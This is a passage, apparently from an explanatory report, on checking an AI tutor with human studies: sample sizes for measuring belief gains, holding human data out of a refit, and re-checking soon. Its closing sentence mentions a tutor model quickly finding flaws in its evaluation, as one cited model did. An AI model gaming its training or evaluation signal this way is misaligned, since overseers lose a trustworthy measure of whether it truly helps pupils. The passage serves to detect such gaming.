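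The number of people needed is manageable. If people's belief gains have a standard deviation of 0.3, measuring the average gain to within 0.05 takes about 140 people, or about 420 for all three rounds. That is far fewer than the number of test answers needed for training. Separate results for weaker pupils or for each type of explanation would take more people, and so would a second test a week later.

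The developer should also keep some of the human data out of the refit, or there will be no independent way to tell whether it worked. The next check should come soon afterwards, because the tutor may quickly find another flaw, as Lyu and colleagues' model did.
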